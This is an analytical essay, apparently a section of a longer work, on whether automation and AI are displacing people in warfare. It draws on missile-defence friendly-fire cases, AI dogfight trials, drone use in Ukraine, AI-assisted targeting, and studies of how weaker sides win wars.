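A radar 20 metres up a ship's mast picks up a missile flying 2.5 metres above the waves when it is about 25 km away. The missile reaches the ship 83 seconds later if it flies at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, or 29 seconds later at 850 metres per second.

The crew can't spend all of that time deciding. The radar has to track the object long enough to measure its course. Then a person or a computer has to judge what the object is and whose it is, check the rules on when to shoot, and fire. The interceptor also needs time to reach the object. Suppose tracking takes 5 seconds, the interceptor averages 900 metres per second, and it must hit the object at least 2 km from the ship. A careful crew also wants time for a second shot, and needs 3 seconds to see whether the first one hit.

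| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From detection to impact | 83 s | 29 s |
| Left for deciding, if one shot is enough | 69 s | 20 s |
| Left for deciding, with time for a second shot | 62 s | 10 s |

Ten seconds may be enough for a trained person to approve one shot, but if four fast missiles arrive together, that person has only two and a half seconds for each. To take over this task, a machine had to be much faster than a person, with judgment that was good enough but not necessarily better.

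People also die when crews don't use the machine. The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun on many American warships, searches for targets, tracks them and fires by itself once the crew switches it to automatic. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark while the ship's Phalanx was on standby. The gun did not fire, and the attack killed 37 sailors.

Placing radar higher can give people more time to decide. A radar in an aircraft at 9,000 metres could in principle detect the same low-flying missile from almost 400 km away, 22 minutes before impact at the slower speed and nearly 8 minutes at the faster one. A navy that wants people to approve each shot can therefore give them more time by raising its radar, as well as by buying faster computers.

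### From approving to interrupting

The American Patriot system defends places on land against aircraft and missiles. Its operators can choose a semi-automatic mode, in which a person must authorise each shot, or an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless a person stops it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that its designers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Little else at that altitude could be mistaken for a warhead, and in a nuclear war almost any risk of error would have been acceptable. Patriot operates in much lower and more crowded air, where a radar contact may be an airliner or a friendly jet.

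When the US Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. This changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because Patriot now had to stop ballistic missiles, which come in too fast for a person to work through each step. According to Hawley, the Army was so pleased with the results that it made automatic operation its normal practice. It then gave operators less training and put less experienced people in the crews, assuming that a more automated system required less of them.

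During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. But Patriot also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

The system first shot down a British Tornado, which it had misidentified as a missile homing in on its radar. Commanders then told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that a person would check again before anything fired. When a battery later reported a ballistic missile, which was a false track caused by electronic interference, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered launchers brought to "ready". Hawley believes the officer only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so a launcher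 fired once it was ready. The interceptor flew towards the false track, switched on its own seeker, and detected and hit a US Navy F-18.

A very accurate machine can still fire on friendly aircraft if it has enough chances. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the first month, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. Patriot shot down two of these aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 sorties. The Defense Science Board adds that batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so the error rate per observation was even lower. Patriot would have scored almost perfectly on a test that counted correct classifications, yet two of its eleven engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft.

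In these cases, operators could have contributed evidence that Patriot's software did not use, such as when friendly aircraft were due home or whether a neighbouring radar had also detected the missile. But the Tornado battery was working without its communications equipment, which was still in transit, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. The electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft also worked badly. Crews had learned to trust the software and lacked the information to question it.

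Hawley doubts that training alone can fix this. A general asked him how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are poor at watching a reliable machine for a rare fault, and as they watch, they lose the skill to do its work themselves. A person on the loop may then add nothing beyond formal approval. Hawley described these problems in a paper for the Army in 1992, eleven years before the losses.

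The Defense Science Board and the Army's own researchers recommended giving operators more control, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. In Iraq, the US Air Force went further and forbade Patriot batteries to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this took Patriot "out of the fight", because a request for permission can take longer than a ballistic missile's flight. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles, but a rule that saves airmen can easily lead to more deaths on the ground than it prevents in the air. In 1991, a software error stopped a Patriot battery from engaging a missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks.

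Human approval doesn't prevent such errors either. In 1988 the captain of the cruiser USS Vincennes authorised the shot that destroyed an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. His crew told him the plane was descending towards the ship, but the ship's computers recorded it climbing. In December 2024, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*, an American warship shot down a US Navy Super Hornet that it had mistaken for a Houthi missile. Both crew members ejected safely.

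In missile defence, machines have taken over much of the work of deciding on individual shots. People still choose the mode, the area to defend and the kinds of object the system may fire at. These choices matter a great deal. In 2003, commanders changed the rules twice within weeks. One change was ineffective, and the other was so strict that it made the weapon nearly useless.

### Dogfights in simulators and in the air

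In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held simulated dogfights between programs from eight companies. The winner, from Heron Systems, then fought an experienced F-16 pilot who had recently graduated from the Air Force's weapons instructor course. It beat him 5–0 (*Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). However, an Air Force weapons expert told Aviation Today (2020) that the program always knew the exact position and movement of both aircraft, which never happens in combat. It also had not learned the safety rules that pilots follow in training fights.

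DARPA chose dogfights because pilots begin with them. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, a 2021 paper by one of the competing teams, treats basic manoeuvres as something a pilot must master before escorting other aircraft or attacking air defences.

Winning such a fight also matters less than it used to. Fighters now mostly shoot at opponents beyond visual range, according to *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024), so pilots mainly have to work out from incomplete radar data who is there and what they intend.

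Flight tests followed in December 2022, when AI programs flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, over California (DARPA, 2023). In 2023 the X-62A fought practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls these the first such tests in the air. The team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software in 21 flights, according to Edwards Air Force Base. Neither DARPA nor the Air Force's laboratory would say who won (The Washington Times, 2024). The tests showed that a learning program can fly a real fighter close to another without colliding, but not whether it fights better than a person. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by a military test pilot, adds that the X-62A did not use real combat sensors or face jamming or uncooperative opponents.

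In May and June 2025, Sweden tested Centaur, a program made by the German company Helsing, in longer-range air combat. Centaur controlled a Gripen E fighter over the Baltic against a second Gripen flown by a human pilot. According to Saab (2025), which builds the Gripen, Centaur used the aircraft's own sensors, manoeuvred by itself and told the safety pilot when to fire. The safety pilot could take back control at any time. Helsing (2025) claims "human-level capabilities" for Centaur, but it sells the program and published no score.

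### Uncrewed wingmen

The US Air Force plans to pair its fighters with uncrewed jets called Collaborative Combat Aircraft. In June 2026 it awarded contracts to produce the first of them and the software that flies them (D'Urso 2026, *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*). It wants at least 500 by 2032, and another 500 drones to replace its MQ-9 Reapers (Trevithick 2026, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*). The uncrewed jets have not yet fought in combat. In September the Air Force was still preparing for their first large exercise, Emerald Flag. The exercise will be a new chance to test them alongside crewed aircraft (Trevithick 2026, *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*).

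In October 2026, an F-22 pilot directed an uncrewed jet, Anduril's YFQ-44A, in flight. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the pilot gave general orders and software on the jet worked out how to carry them out. The software flew the jet, but the pilot still decided what to use it for.

Firing is harder to classify. In July, a YFQ-44A launched a real missile at a digital target. The U.S. Air Force promises in *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* that only a human operator will decide to release a weapon. In the same announcement, the general in charge of the programme says that the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". Both statements are true if the pilot picks the target and the aircraft carries out the remaining steps. But if the parameters are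 an area of sky and a one-hour window, the pilot has approved a kind of target rather than a specific shot, much as a Patriot commander does.

Adding uncrewed wingmen need not reduce the number of pilots. When the Air Force first planned around 1,000 wingmen in 2023, it assumed two for each of 500 crewed fighters, so two-thirds of the aircraft would be uncrewed but 500 pilots would still be flying. The Air Force is also funding a new crewed fighter, the F-47, and the Navy is funding another, the F/A-XX, which it hopes to fly from carriers in the early 2030s. The Navy is behind on wingmen but may pair them with its existing F-35Cs before then, according to UA.News' *US Navy may pair drones with F-35C fighters*.

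Navies and air forces would deploy the uncrewed jets mainly because they can accept losing them. An uncrewed jet puts no pilot's life or training at risk, even if its software flies worse than a pilot would. A cheaper, more expendable machine can therefore take over the riskiest flying while people keep making the decisions. This differs from the displacement argument, in which machines enter combat because they make better decisions.

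### Drones over Ukraine

Low cost has mattered even more in Ukraine. In March 2025 Roman Kostenko, who chaired a defence committee in the Ukrainian parliament, told The New York Times that drones caused about 70% of casualties on both sides. In January 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that drones had hit over 80% of Russian targets and that video confirmed almost 820,000 hits in 2025. Ukraine has reasons to publish high figures, and several drones often hit the same vehicle, but independent analysts agree that drones have overtaken artillery as the main cause of death.

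Most of these drones have a human pilot. The pilot of a small attack drone wears goggles that show the picture from its camera. The crew usually has two to four people, including one who prepares the explosives and often one who flies a second drone to find targets and guide the first. An attack drone in flight therefore takes more people to operate than a rifle does. The crew works from a cellar or dugout some kilometres behind the front, and each attack drone flies only once.

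Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds, of the British think tank RUSI, estimated in early 2025 that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's small attack drones did not reach their targets. Jakub Jajcay, who served in a Ukrainian drone team, recorded hits on 43% of flights. The success rate fell to between 20% and 30% when he also counted requests the team could not attempt because of weather or faulty equipment.

A common reason drone strikes fail is that the drone loses its radio link near the target, where jammers are closest and hills block the signal. To deal with this, software can take over the final approach. The pilot flies most of the way and marks a target on the screen, and the software keeps the drone pointed at it if the picture breaks up. In a 2025 study for the American think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar reported that autonomous navigation raised the success rate from 10–20% to around 70–80%. Her figures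 come largely from people who build or use such systems, and conditions vary greatly along the front.

If her figures are right, a crew that flies ten drones a day goes from one or two hits to seven or eight. An army could then get the same number of hits from a fifth of the crews. Ukraine has instead expanded its drone units, because it has far more targets than it can hit. Making each hit cheaper has so far increased demand for drone crews, as the cash machine did for bank tellers. Drones that trail a thin optical fibre also defeat jamming, but they do it without any automation and keep the pilot in control to the end.

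The software in these drones recognises a shape that the pilot has already chosen, for the last few seconds of a flight. It is no better than the pilot at judging the battlefield. If the pilot marks the wrong vehicle, the software makes the drone more likely to hit that vehicle.

### Choosing targets

Armies also have to decide which vehicles and buildings to attack. Staff officers compare satellite pictures, intercepted messages and agents' reports to identify a possible target. They then estimate who would be hurt, choose a weapon and ask a commander for approval. Much of this work is searching and copying, which computers do well.

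The best-known claim that software has reduced the staff needed for targeting comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used the Maven Smart System to gather battlefield information on one screen. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that, in exercises, the corps had matched the output of the 2003 Iraq invasion's targeting cell with about 20 people instead of roughly 2,000. The corps was assessing its own system, and nobody was jamming its networks or hiding from its satellites as a real enemy would. The comparison also doesn't cover accuracy.

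Israel used a similar gain to find more targets. Its former chief of staff Aviv Kochavi said in 2023 that the army once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a new system produced 100 a day when it went into use in 2021. In 2024, +972 Magazine quoted unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who said they spent about 20 seconds on each person marked by a program called Lavender. The army disputed this and said analysts examined every target independently.

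For later wars, there are more claims than measurements. After Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, the Associated Press reported, citing Israeli officials, that AI had helped sift intelligence for targets. The operation also depended on years of planning and on agents who had smuggled drones into Iran. When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in 2026, US Central Command said that it had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that AI tools did in seconds work that used to take hours or days, and that people still made the final decisions.

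A smaller staff can leave less time for each of those decisions. If 20 people worked around the clock to handle 1,000 targets in a day, each target would get 29 minutes of one person's attention. With 2,000 people, it would get 48 hours. Actual staffing in 2026 is not public, and planners had prepared many of the targets long before. But software does not necessarily reduce the time needed to check whether a building still matches its description in the file. On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab, beside an Iranian naval base, and killed well over a hundred people. The New York Times reported that a US military inquiry had preliminarily attributed the strike to outdated target data. It has not been publicly established whether AI played any part in that mistake.

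Software may well have displaced many people from assembling target lists. The evidence that it can replace the people who question those lists is much weaker, and the faster a list grows, the less time officers may have to approve it.

### Holding ground

Machines have displaced infantry least. A drone can stop the enemy from using an area by killing anyone who crosses it. But an army that wants to use the area itself needs people who can stay there through fog and jamming, search cellars, take prisoners, distinguish farmers from scouts and repair equipment. In the battle for Pokrovsk in 2025, Russian soldiers in groups of two or three slipped between thinly held Ukrainian positions, often in bad weather that grounded drones.

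Ground robots have begun to take over parts of this work. Most carry ammunition and food forward and wounded soldiers back, over tracks too dangerous for lorries. In December 2024, Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry. In July 2025, the Third Assault Brigade said that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its robots. It later said that a robot with a machine gun had helped to hold a position for about six weeks. Operators steered it remotely and regularly brought it back to reload it and charge its batteries.

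These accounts come from the units themselves, which seek recruits and donations, and successful attacks are more likely to become public than failed ones. Still, they show that a remote-controlled machine can sometimes do a rifleman's most dangerous job. People controlled the machines by radio and made the decisions, so the accounts don't show that a machine can decide better than a rifleman.

Some Chinese military writers expect machines to take over more of combat. In 2016 Chen Hanghui, of the Nanjing Army Command College, predicted that people would hand most decisions to machines once combat became too fast for the human brain, and that soldiers might eventually leave the fighting altogether. Bariiev (2025) quotes him approvingly in *The Singularity Warfare*, but also quotes the American defence analyst Paul Scharre, who thought that machine swarms across a whole battlefield were "likely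 decades away, if at all". Ten years after Chen's article, missile defence has become too fast for people. In the infantry war in Ukraine, a position can take weeks to change hands, so deciding faster gives a machine much less of an advantage.

### Where the people went

Uncrewed aircraft still need many people to operate them. In 2011 the US Air Force said it took 168 people to keep one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours and 300 for the larger Global Hawk, while an F-16 mission needed fewer than 100. The drone personnel included pilots working in shifts, camera operators, mechanics and analysts who watched the video. The comparison slightly favors the F-16, because its missions usually last only a few hours. The Predator may well have needed fewer people per hour in the air. But it removed only one person from the aircraft, and its constant video created work for dozens of others.

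A Patriot battery has around 90 soldiers, but only three of them sit at the controls in combat. The others move, power, guard, repair and reload the battery, none of which its automatic mode does.

Armies have been moving people away from the point of contact for much longer than they have had computers. The American military historian Trevor Dupuy estimated how much ground a force of 100,000 occupied in different periods, which gives these densities:

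| Period | Soldiers per square kilometre |
|---|---|
| Antiquity | 100,000 |
| Napoleonic Wars | about 5,000 |
| American Civil War | about 3,900 |
| First World War | about 400 |
| Second World War | about 36 |
| Arab–Israeli war of 1973 | about 25 |

The density of soldiers on the battlefield fell by a factor of 4,000, because soldiers who stood close together were easy targets for rifles, artillery and aircraft. Over the same period armies grew enormously, and they employed more soldiers in the Second World War than in any earlier war, so the fall in density did not mean that people were disappearing from war.

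Soldiers have spread out, and many have changed jobs. The US Army historian John McGrath found that combat troops made up about half of the American force in France in 1918 but only about 30% of the Army in the 1991 Gulf War. The others drove lorries, repaired engines and ran headquarters. Soldiers are also spread out in Ukraine, where a front-line position may hold two or three. Yet Volodymyr Zelensky put Ukraine's armed forces at 880,000 people in January 2025, and Vladimir Putin said later that year that more than 700,000 Russian troops were at the front.

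To find out whether machines remove people from war or only move them to other jobs, researchers would have to count everyone an army needs to achieve a given result, including those who build, supply and repair its machines, and see whether the total falls. Nobody has published such a count for Ukraine. Russia, however, clearly regards Ukrainian drones as dependent on people. Its drone unit Rubikon deliberately hunts Ukrainian drone crews because the drones cannot fly without them.

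## Whether the better-equipped side wins the war

Drones, missile defences and faster targeting help an army win engagements. The displacement argument holds only if winning engagements leads to winning wars so reliably that an army led by people hardly ever beats one led by machines.

### How much an advantage is worth

Economists who study conflict often work out a side's chance of winning with a contest success function. If x and y are the strengths of the two sides, the usual form is

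chance that the first side wins = x^m / (x^m + y^m)

The exponent m is the decisiveness of the contest, meaning how far a small advantage in strength raises the chance of winning. At m = 0, strength makes no difference and each side wins half the time. At higher values the stronger side does better:

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning if 20% stronger | Chance of winning if twice as strong |
|---|---|---|
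| 0.5 | 52% | 59% |
| 1 | 55% | 67% |
| 5 | 71% | 97% |
| 20 | 97% | over 99.9% |

The stronger side's odds of winning are (x/y)^m to 1, where x and y are the stronger and weaker sides' strengths and a higher m means a more decisive war. For human-led armies to win only one war in 20, the odds against them must be 19 to 1. That requires an m of about 16 if machines make an army 20% stronger, or just over 4 if they make it twice as strong. The argument therefore holds only if wars are very decisive or the machines' advantage is very large.

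Nobody knows the value of m for war, partly because nobody can measure strength reliably before the fighting starts. The formula also doesn't allow for draws, although many wars end in a compromise.

A small advantage in each engagement could still make a side very likely to win the war. Suppose a side wins 55% of engagements, and the war goes to whoever wins most of them. That side would win the war about 84% of the time over 101 engagements, and more than 99% of the time over 1,001. But this assumes that the number of engagements won decides the war, and that the losing side keeps fighting in the same way. Neither assumption fits the record of wars between strong and weak opponents very well.

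### Weak states that beat strong ones

Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, studied wars between unequal opponents from 1800 to 1998. He measured each side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces, then halved the stronger side's figure to allow for commitments elsewhere. He included a war only if the halved figure was still at least five times the weaker side's. The weaker side won nearly 30% of these wars, and it won more often over time.

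If a side with at least five times its opponent's power wins about 70% of the time, m is at most about 0.5. At that value, a 20% advantage in power raises the chance of winning only from 50% to 52%.

This estimate is probably too low, for three reasons. Multiplying population by soldiers exaggerates the gap between a large country and a small one. Arreguín-Toft counted stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the strong side. And weak states with no hope of winning often give in without a fight, so the wars that are fought are disproportionately ones in which the weak side had some hidden advantage. Even so, the true figure would have to be many times higher for a 20% advantage to make defeat rare.

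Arreguín-Toft attributes the upsets to the combination of strategies the two sides chose. A direct strategy aims to destroy the enemy's armed forces or stop them from taking territory. An indirect strategy aims to break the enemy's will to keep fighting, for example through guerrilla warfare or attacks on civilians. The strong side won 76% of the wars in which both sides chose the same approach, but the weak side won 63% of those in which their approaches differed. Wars also lasted longer when the approaches differed, at 4.9 years on average compared with 2.7. A long war gives voters or rival politicians in the stronger country more time to turn against it.

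In Vietnam, the United States had about 49 times as much power as North Vietnam on this measure. American troops destroyed North Vietnamese regular units in one pitched battle after another. The North's leaders studied these battles and told their soldiers to fight so close to the Americans that artillery and aircraft could not help. They also increasingly avoided pitched battles, which the United States kept winning, and moved more of their effort into the guerrilla war.

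The theory explains fewer of the upsets than its percentages suggest. A reading note by the French Ministry of Defence (2013) reproduces the results and the number of wars from Arreguín-Toft's later book, which extends the record to 2003. The two sides chose opposite approaches in only 22 wars, and the weak side won 14 of them. It also won about 35 of the 151 wars in which both sides chose the same approach. Most victories by weak states therefore came in wars that, according to the theory, they should have lost.

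Arreguín-Toft also defined one category in a way that makes the theory look better than it is. He counted a bombing campaign as an indirect attack on civilians if the attacker continued after its own assessments had cast serious doubt on the campaign, which builds some of the failure into the definition. Other political scientists object that he pooled several types of war, which may have different causes of victory.

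If Arreguín-Toft is even partly right, a machine that chose strategies well would be very useful, and it could help the weak side as much as the strong one. But he points out that commanders cannot choose freely. Armies buy equipment and train soldiers for one kind of war years in advance, so a force built around tanks cannot become a guerrilla movement even if a machine recommends it.

### Tanks and helicopters against insurgents

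Better equipment may even make an army worse at some wars. *Rage against the Machines* (Lyall and Wilson, 2009) examined 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005, all fought mainly by guerrilla methods and with at least 1,000 battle deaths. The great powers defeated 81% of the insurgencies they faced before the First World War and 40% afterwards. For other states, the figure fell from 80% to 33%.

Lyall and Wilson attribute much of the decline to armies' use of motor vehicles. Nineteenth-century armies took their food and fodder from the places where they fought, often by force, so their soldiers dealt with local people every day and learned who was who. A motorised army brings its fuel and spare parts from home and passes through villages in vehicles. It learns less about the population and has a harder time telling insurgents from everyone else. When it punishes the wrong people, it gives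 others a reason to join the insurgency.

Lyall and Wilson divided armies after 1917 into four groups by the number of soldiers per armoured vehicle. The least mechanised had more than 834 soldiers per vehicle and the most mechanised had between 11 and 108. The estimated probability of victory was 50% lower for the most mechanised group than for the least, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 7% to 89%. The result held among wars that began in the same decade, so it does not merely reflect the passage of time. After 1945, states that used more than 25 helicopters in a war won 4 out of 32, while those that used fewer or none won 41 out of 103.

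Governments may send helicopters to wars they are already struggling to win, which would produce the same pattern even if helicopters helped. Politics also mattered at least as much as equipment. The government's estimated chance of victory was 87% lower when insurgents had both foreign aid and a refuge across the border, and 59% lower when the government was a foreign occupier.

Lyall and Wilson also compared two American divisions in northern Iraq in 2003 and 2004. The 101st Air Assault Division had 68 soldiers per vehicle and made 200 to 250 patrols a day, mostly on foot. The 4th Infantry Division had 10 per vehicle. Its task force had 35,000 soldiers, compared with the 101st's 20,000, but averaged only 169 patrols a day, and its soldiers usually stayed in their vehicles. The 101st learned more and had more success. Lyall and Wilson call this comparison suggestive, since it rests partly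 on 25 survey responses and one author's service in Iraq.

The theory fits other units in Iraq less well. In *Rethinking Counterinsurgent Force Design and Employment*, Van Wie describes an American armoured brigade that arrived in Ramadi in 2006, when insurgents were making close to 100 attacks a day. It cleared districts with tanks, then set up 12 outposts in the city and sent out more foot patrols. Violence fell steadily over nine months. Van Wie, an American infantry officer, concludes that the way a unit fights matters more than how many vehicles it has. With a co-author, he also found that armoured units in Iraq caused fewer civilian casualties between 2004 and 2008 than units on foot, perhaps because soldiers behind armour have time to look before they shoot. Mehrl (2023), in *Rage and the Machines*, found no relation between mechanisation and the number of civilians killed in conflicts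 from 1989 to 2016.

Neither of these casualty results tests whether vehicles cut an army off from information, the part of the theory most relevant to AI. If Lyall and Wilson are right that they do, heavily equipped armies lost because they knew too little. A tank doesn't help an army learn about a village, but a machine that could translate every conversation and compare thousands of reports might. It would still need villagers willing to talk, and the soldiers Lyall and Wilson interviewed said people talked to troops who shared their risks.

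### How armies use their weapons

The American political scientist Stephen Biddle examined battles between regular armies in his 2004 book *Military Power*. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Trevor Dupuy and Technological Determinism in Digital Age Warfare*, he sorts theories of victory into three groups, which credit greater numbers, better technology, or the way an army uses its forces. He argues that none of the three had firm evidence, but defends a version of the third.

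Biddle thinks that successful armies since 1918 have survived modern firepower by the same methods. They spread out, use cover, move in small groups while others suppress the enemy with fire, and combine infantry, tanks and artillery. In defence, they also hold their ground in depth and keep reserves. Biddle's main cases are three battles in which numbers or technology should have made the result easy to predict. In March 1918, German troops with hardly any tanks broke through British trenches that had seemed impregnable. In July 1944, over a thousand British tanks attacked near Caen after a huge bombardment, and a deep German defence stopped them within about ten kilometres. In February 1991, American armour destroyed Iraqi Republican Guard units almost without loss. Superior technology was so effective in that battle because the Iraqis made mistakes. In computer simulations of it, American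 losses rose sharply if the Iraqis prepared their positions properly, and also if the Americans lost their thermal sights.

Three battles cannot establish a general law, and a historian who knows the result may judge the loser's methods unfairly. Biddle's theory is also limited to land battles. It does not cover war at sea or in the air, where technology may matter more, or explain how a side can win its battles and still lose the war for political reasons.

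Trevor Dupuy reached a similar view from longer records. Weapons have become far deadlier since 1600, yet armies' average daily casualty rates have mostly fallen because soldiers changed how they fought. Dupuy found only six periods in which an army had fully matched its tactics to its weapons and won decisively with light losses, from Alexander the Great's army to the German army of 1940. He thought only nuclear weapons might have changed the balance of power by themselves.

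Such findings, which people often cite against the idea that machines will decide wars, count against it only if the machines are weapons. Placing a reserve, choosing a route and timing a bombardment are all decisions, and if these matter more than the quality of tanks, a machine that makes better decisions could be more valuable than any tank. Biddle's work therefore gives some support to the premise that signal processing decides wars. However, the good decisions in the battles he studied came from thousands of junior leaders as well as from the general, so a program at headquarters would improve only some of them.

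### Whether cheap prediction makes people more valuable

In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) argue that machines will make people more important in war. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a shape in a photograph is a tank. Judgement means deciding what matters and how much, such as how many civilian deaths an attack on that tank would justify. Machine learning makes prediction easier, so armies will do more of it. Each prediction needs data and a person's judgement to be useful, so demand for both should rise, just as cheaper bread raises demand for butter.

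They expect the result to depend on the task:

| | Plenty of data | Little data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear aims | Machines take over (supply, administration) | Automation is risky (errors in targeting) |
| Difficult judgement | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People do better (strategy, command) |

They place war mostly in the right-hand column because enemies hide and deceive. An enemy facing a machine that solves one problem well will also try to present it with a different problem, corrupt its data, or attack the cohesion of the people who guide it. In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) repeat the conclusion that AI will make the human element more important, and they expect more uncertainty and controversy in war.

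An American exercise in 2002 shows how a weaker side can choose tactics that counter better equipment. The retired Marine general Paul Van Riper commanded the weaker side against a fleet with advanced electronic surveillance. According to the Dupuy Institute, he sent orders by motorcycle, launched aircraft with light signals instead of radio, found the fleet with small boats and then fired enough cruise missiles at once to overwhelm its defences. He destroyed sixteen warships in the simulation. His opponents were also people, and a machine might have adapted faster than they did or been easier to fool.

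John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Amir Husain, an AI entrepreneur, expect people to contribute much less. In *On Hyperwar* (2017), an article for the U.S. Naval Institute, they define "hyperwar" as combat with almost no human decisions between observing and acting. They argue that the side with more automation would win because it reacts faster and can coordinate many actions at once. A small force could find a place that the enemy cannot reinforce in time, gather there, strike and scatter, and repeat this until it has worn down a larger army. Machines can also copy a skill to one another immediately, while each new human pilot has to learn it from the beginning.

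Allen and Husain's evidence is a pair of imaginary naval battles. In the first, a swarm of drones cripples an American destroyer before the crew can respond. In the second, the ship has its own swarm and survives, and the captain realises that nearly every step that required a person had put the ship at risk. Both battles last minutes, and Allen and Husain say little about why winning them would win the war.

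Faster decisions help most where deciding takes up most of the time, as in air defence. Suppose a brigade needs 24 hours between attacks, six for planning and 18 for moving, repairing and bringing up ammunition. A machine that plans instantly would let it attack four times in three days instead of three times. If this makes the brigade a third stronger, its chance of winning is 57% at m = 1 and 81% at m = 5. A faster computer would add nothing further, because the other work would still take 18 hours.

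Gerras and Hill argue against the belief that people have some permanent advantage over machines. They consider experts' intuition and also the gut feelings that evolution gave people, which a machine cannot acquire in the same way, but reply that a machine only needs to reach the right decision and may do so by quite different means. They also warn that an army that assumes human superiority will fund only AI that keeps people in control, and so will never find out whether it was right.

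All of these writers' arguments depend to some extent on machines that did not exist when they wrote. Allen and Husain assume that reliable machines will arrive, while Goldfarb and Lindsay rest a large part of their case on the assumption that such machines won't. Writing two years before ChatGPT, they described recent progress as better prediction, with little movement towards general intelligence. They expected junior soldiers to need a hacker's skills to reprogram systems in the field, but language models now write code well. They also say that when people can state in advance what should happen in each case, one act of judgement can govern many decisions and a machine can do the rest. Language models can follow instructions in ordinary words, so people can settle many more cases in advance, though this can fail, as it did when the AI shop manager lost track of its own attendance policy.

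Goldfarb and Lindsay use "judgement" for two kinds of work that may have different futures. Noticing that the data no longer fit, or working out what a local quarrel means, is a skill, and machines may become better at it than people. Choosing what a war is for and how much to sacrifice for it is a matter of preference. A machine can give good advice about that choice, but greater skill does not make its preferences the right ones to follow. This part of their argument does not depend on the limits of AI in 2020. However, setting those aims requires far fewer people than they predicted, since a cabinet could do it for an entire army. Allen and Husain agree that people would still provide "broad, high-level inputs", so they differ from Goldfarb and Lindsay mainly over how often anyone must step in afterwards.

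Gerras and Hill ask only that armies test whether people do better than machines, so their argument depends least on what machines can do in a given year, but it also cannot show that machines will win wars.

### No machine-led army has fought

In every war in these studies, people led both armies. Arreguín-Toft compares large forces with small ones, and Lyall and Wilson compare armies with more or fewer vehicles. *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged* points out that until very recently people made all the decisions in war, even as weapons changed enormously. Nobody has observed a war between a human-led army and a machine-led one, so nobody can calculate from the record how often the machine-led army would win.

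The closest substitute is a battle in which one side's commanders knew much more than the other's. That advantage decided the Battle of Midway in 1942 but not the Battle of Crete a year earlier. Before Midway, American codebreakers worked out where and roughly when the Japanese fleet would attack. This let three American aircraft carriers ambush four Japanese ones and sink them all. The commander of Crete had received decoded messages that set out the German plan to land on the island from the air, but he still lost it. His troops were short of radios, transport and air cover, and he misread part of what he had received.

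Midway also shows that winning a battle may not decide a war. If the Americans had lost all three carriers there, Japan would have gained time, but American shipyards completed more than a dozen large carriers before the war ended, and Japan could not have matched that output.

These examples concern better information, but a machine might also make better decisions, act faster and work without fatigue. An advantage in ability much larger than any between two human staffs could overcome shortages that defeated human commanders. The historical record makes this look less certain but doesn't rule it out.

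### When both sides have equal machines

A large gap in equipment may not last. Arreguín-Toft quotes the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, who argued that military competition makes rivals more alike because each has to respond to what the others do. Software should spread faster than most weapons. Allen and Husain count the ease of copying it as an advantage, but this also helps rivals, because a stolen program works as well as the original.

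To see what equality would do, suppose that an army's strength is the quality of its decisions multiplied by its resources. If both sides have equally good machines, the quality of decisions cancels out, and the odds become

(first side's resources / second side's resources)^m

When both sides have equally good machines, the machines give neither side an edge, much as a trading tool earns no extra profit once everybody has it. The side with more shells, factories, allies or willing soldiers then has the advantage, as it would if both sides had equally good human generals. Wars need not become shorter or less bloody. Dupuy thought that most wars had been fought without a clear technological advantage, and some of them were very long.

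Armies with equally good programs will not always make equally good decisions. One army may have better data because it has fought recently, or because its enemy's communications are easier to intercept. A side that gets a new model six months early also has an advantage if the war is fought in that time. Arreguín-Toft doubts that all rivals become alike. He argues that after 1945 strong states copied the German armoured campaigns of the Second World War, while weaker movements copied Mao Zedong's guerrilla war. A country that cannot afford its enemy's machines may likewise fight in a way that makes them less useful.

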